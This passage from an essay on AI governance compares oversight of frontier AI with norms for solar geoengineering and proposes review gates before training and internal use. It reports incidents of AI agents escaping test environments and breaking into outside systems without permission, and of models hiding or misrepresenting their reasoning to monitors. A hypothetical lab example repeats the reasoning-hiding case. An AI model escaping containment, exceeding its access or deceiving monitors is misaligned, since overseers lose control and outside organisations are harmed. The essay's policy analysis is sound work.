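3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

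*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed in December to each hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The order is a little odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

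Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor. Companies do this with their financial accounts too, and it has gone badly. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for advising it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and limited the other work those auditors could do for their clients. AI auditors have no such board and no agreed standards to audit against.

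Even an honest auditor may not know what to look for, because every control could work as designed and still be too weak. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute said there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

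Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's staff will tell them. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni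 said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it means. A company can have good reasons to keep some things from an evaluator, such as customers' data or unfixed security flaws. But the dispute is bad for independent assessment whoever is right, because an employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less next time.

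It would help if the company and the evaluator agreed in writing, before an evaluation starts, on which staff the evaluator may question, what those staff may share, and who outside the company will decide doubtful cases. Amodei has proposed going further. His principles for a law on AI include evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

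None of this gives the assessor the power to stop anything, which a stage gate would. An auditor under the accord reports to the company's directors, who can proceed regardless of the findings.

### Release comes too late

The fifth Oxford Principle calls for governance to be in place before deployment. That works for solar geoengineering because simulating it on a computer doesn't affect the climate. But a powerful AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it, since it may be able to act as soon as it is running.

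For example, Mills (2026) says in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and some of the industry's other most shocking incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

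Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading account of it. Her sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. But Anthropic's spokesperson didn't dispute the point that matters here, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

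Some staff at the two companies want to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would prevent customers from misusing them, but the public would not have seen the most dangerous models in existence, and any rule triggered by release would never apply to them.

The American executive order of June 2026 has this weakness. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. (The period was 90 days in earlier drafts.) If a company trains a model and uses it only for its own research, there is no release, so the 30 days never begin.

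For AGI, then, governance should be in place before training, with further checks before internal use. The White House accord is better than the June order in this respect because its first layer covers training, but it still lets the company decide whether to start training.

### What states have offered each other

States could hardly agree on whether to collect documents about solar geoengineering. They meet more often about AI but don't agree much more. In the summer of 2026, the UN brought all 193 members to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, informed by a report from a new international scientific panel. That season's meetings showed the US and China moving further apart, according to Brookings' briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

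The most ambitious current proposal is British. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
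- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are close to the Oxford rules on disclosure and assessment. The first is a standard for the technology itself, and there may be no known way to meet it for a very powerful system. Burnham hasn't proposed a way to check whether countries comply or a penalty for those that don't, though it is early and the AI Security Institute has promised draft standards for discussion.

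The G20 would also have to change direction. A meeting in North Carolina in September 2026 had already produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (posted by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, 2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. The American government has been hostile to worldwide rules. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of a speech by its chief technology adviser.

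Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids driving companies abroad. But if the talks fail, as the Swiss proposals on geoengineering did, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a dedicated AI law.

In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. According to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

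The bill would cover unreleased models because it would apply to development, but it is hard to define which systems it should cover. A narrow list of precursor traits might miss the dangerous system, while a broad one could cover products that people already use, which is the complaint in the *Reason* headline. Limits on solar geoengineering are much easier to define, since a treaty can state how many tonnes of sulphur a country may release. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That is easier to define, but AI already does some of the work of building its successors, so someone would still have to decide where the ban begins.

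An American ban would bind several of the leading developers at once, which no voluntary promise has done, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Its sponsors would have to hope that China followed, or that American chip controls kept Chinese companies behind long enough to negotiate.

### A lab decides whether to train a stronger model

Suppose a lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to train a model much stronger than any it has built. Under the stage-gate method, the lab would have to pass a review before each of five steps.

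| Step | What reviewers would ask | Who could refuse | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | What will the model probably be able to do? Could thieves copy it? | A public regulator | Part of the lead, while the lab fixes the problem |
| Train past an agreed point | Is it getting better at hacking, or at hiding its reasoning? | Evaluators based in the lab | A few weeks, since the lab can resume from a saved copy |
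| Use it inside the company | Which computers can it reach? Can people follow the research it does? | The regulator, on the evaluators' advice | The faster research that the model would have made possible |
| Sell access | Could customers do serious harm with it? | The regulator | Revenue, and whatever good the customers would have done |
| Publish the weights | Would it be safe if someone removed its safeguards? | The regulator, after consulting other governments | Some outside research and competition |

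At present the company can overrule everyone at each of these steps, so the third column is a proposal.

At the first gate, the reviewers find that the lab's computers aren't secure enough to protect such a valuable model. They allow training once the lab has fixed this, which takes six weeks. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had voluntarily done something similar, delaying the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

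The second gate needs a trigger, because training has no natural halfway point. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested something that might serve. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he proposed shared limits on development with "perplexity" as a common measure. As Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains, perplexity gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave the pieces of a test passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

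exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity, so reviewers could test a model each time its perplexity fell by an agreed amount, much as they could review a slow SAI programme at every 0.1 °C.

Perplexity can't be the only trigger. The gates would also need to count reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success, because it can make a model far better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. Mills reports that this training is one of the techniques driving the recent gains.

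In this example, the evaluators find at the second gate that the model has begun to hide its reasoning from the monitors. The lab goes back to a saved copy and spends two weeks changing the training. SAI has no equivalent, because nobody can restore an earlier atmosphere. At the third gate, after a four-week review, the regulator lets the model write code on sealed-off computers but won't let it direct research on its successor. At the fourth, the regulator uses the 30 days that the June order currently encourages but doesn't require, then allows sales. The lab decides not to publish the weights.

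The reviews take about 16 weeks in total, which is almost exactly the lab's lead. A lab with a one-month lead couldn't do the reviews alone without falling behind.

Now suppose the regulator is considering refusing the lab outright at the first gate. It estimates that the lab's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a model built by the more careless rival would have a 10% chance. It has no power over the rival, which it thinks is 80% likely to go ahead. If it refuses the lab, the risk is 80% of 10%, or 8%. That is higher than 5%, so it seems the regulator should let the lab continue.

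But this comparison assumes that the rival gives up once the lab has built its model, which it has no obvious reason to do. If the rival is still 80% likely to build its own, the total risk after approval is 5% plus 8% of the remaining 95%, or 12.6%. Refusal is then the safer choice, even though a more careless company takes the lead.

So "someone worse will build it" is a good argument for the lab to go ahead only if building AGI first would stop the rival or make the rival's model much safer. The lab might do that by sharing safety methods, or by finding problems early enough to warn people. The reviewers at the first gate should ask how the lab plans to do it, and should probably refuse if it plans a pivotal act.

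A regulator with power over both labs could do much better. It could refuse both permission to proceed until the risk had fallen, leaving only the danger from developers outside its authority.

### Would the gates do more harm than good?

One complaint is that procedure is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. About 19 million people die every 16 weeks. If the new model would eventually prevent all deaths, and 16 weeks of reviews delayed that by 16 weeks, about 19 million people would die who could have been saved. The reviews would still save lives on balance if they cut the chance of everyone dying by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the model would prevent only one death in a hundred, a cut of less than 0.003 percentage points would be enough.

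Those sums treat all deaths alike and assume that the reviewers find real problems. A review that finds nothing only causes delay, so each gate should have a deadline and published criteria, which the geoengineering projects lacked.

Amodei has experienced the harm of delay himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In January he had dismissed the idea of slowing AI much, but in this September essay he argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks can keep up. By then he had concluded that AI was advancing drastically fast, and it would have been easier to build the gates before that happened.

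The second complaint is that rules restrain only careful people. The record of SPICE, SCoPEx and Make Sunsets supports this. The White House accord has the same weakness, because none of the six companies that signed it is Chinese.

Voluntary gates deserve this criticism, but governments could make them compulsory. This may be more practical than it sounds, because only a few companies can train the strongest models and some of their leaders want limits. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of some of the largest AI companies joined Amodei's call. Supporting a slowdown is easy before it starts, but a government could still act on that support by writing the law. Developers outside its jurisdiction would remain a problem, which is a reason to criticize the lack of an international agreement rather than the gates.

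A third worry is that the gates would protect the big companies from competition. Reviews cost money, and a trillion-dollar company can easily afford one that would bankrupt a start-up. The accord also has its signatories meet regularly to set standards, so the largest companies could write rules that suit them.

Part of the answer is to apply the gates only to training runs above a certain size, because a start-up that can afford to train one of the world's strongest models can also afford a review. A public body should write the criteria, perhaps with the companies' advice. A limit on capabilities could even help smaller rivals, who can catch up while the leader waits at a gate. That is good for competition, but it also shortens the lead that lets a careful company take its time.

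### Which rules transfer best?

From best to worst, the norms probably rank like this:

1. **Independent assessment.** Evaluators already exist and have investigated a serious incident. They need someone other than the company to pay them, and a regulator that can act on what they find.
2. **Disclosure.** Companies can publish risks and incidents without publishing methods. Outsiders lose the ability to check the work for themselves, which they would have with SAI.
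3. **Governance before deployment.** The idea matters more for AGI than for SAI, but "deployment" is the wrong trigger, and no government yet requires permission to train.
4. **Public interest.** Regulation can work without public ownership, as it does for medicines. It is too late to prevent private control and too dangerous to give everyone the weights.
5. **Participation.** Polls and assemblies can show what risks people would accept, but no worldwide body has to listen to them.
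6. **Agreement.** States are far from agreeing, and a secret training run would be much harder to detect than a fleet of aircraft.

If the norms were ranked instead by how much each could achieve, agreement between governments would come near the top, because a regulator that can refuse only one of two rivals may have no good option. It could start with the United States and China, which could do a great deal by themselves, though the other 191 governments would have reason to complain about how the two had decided.
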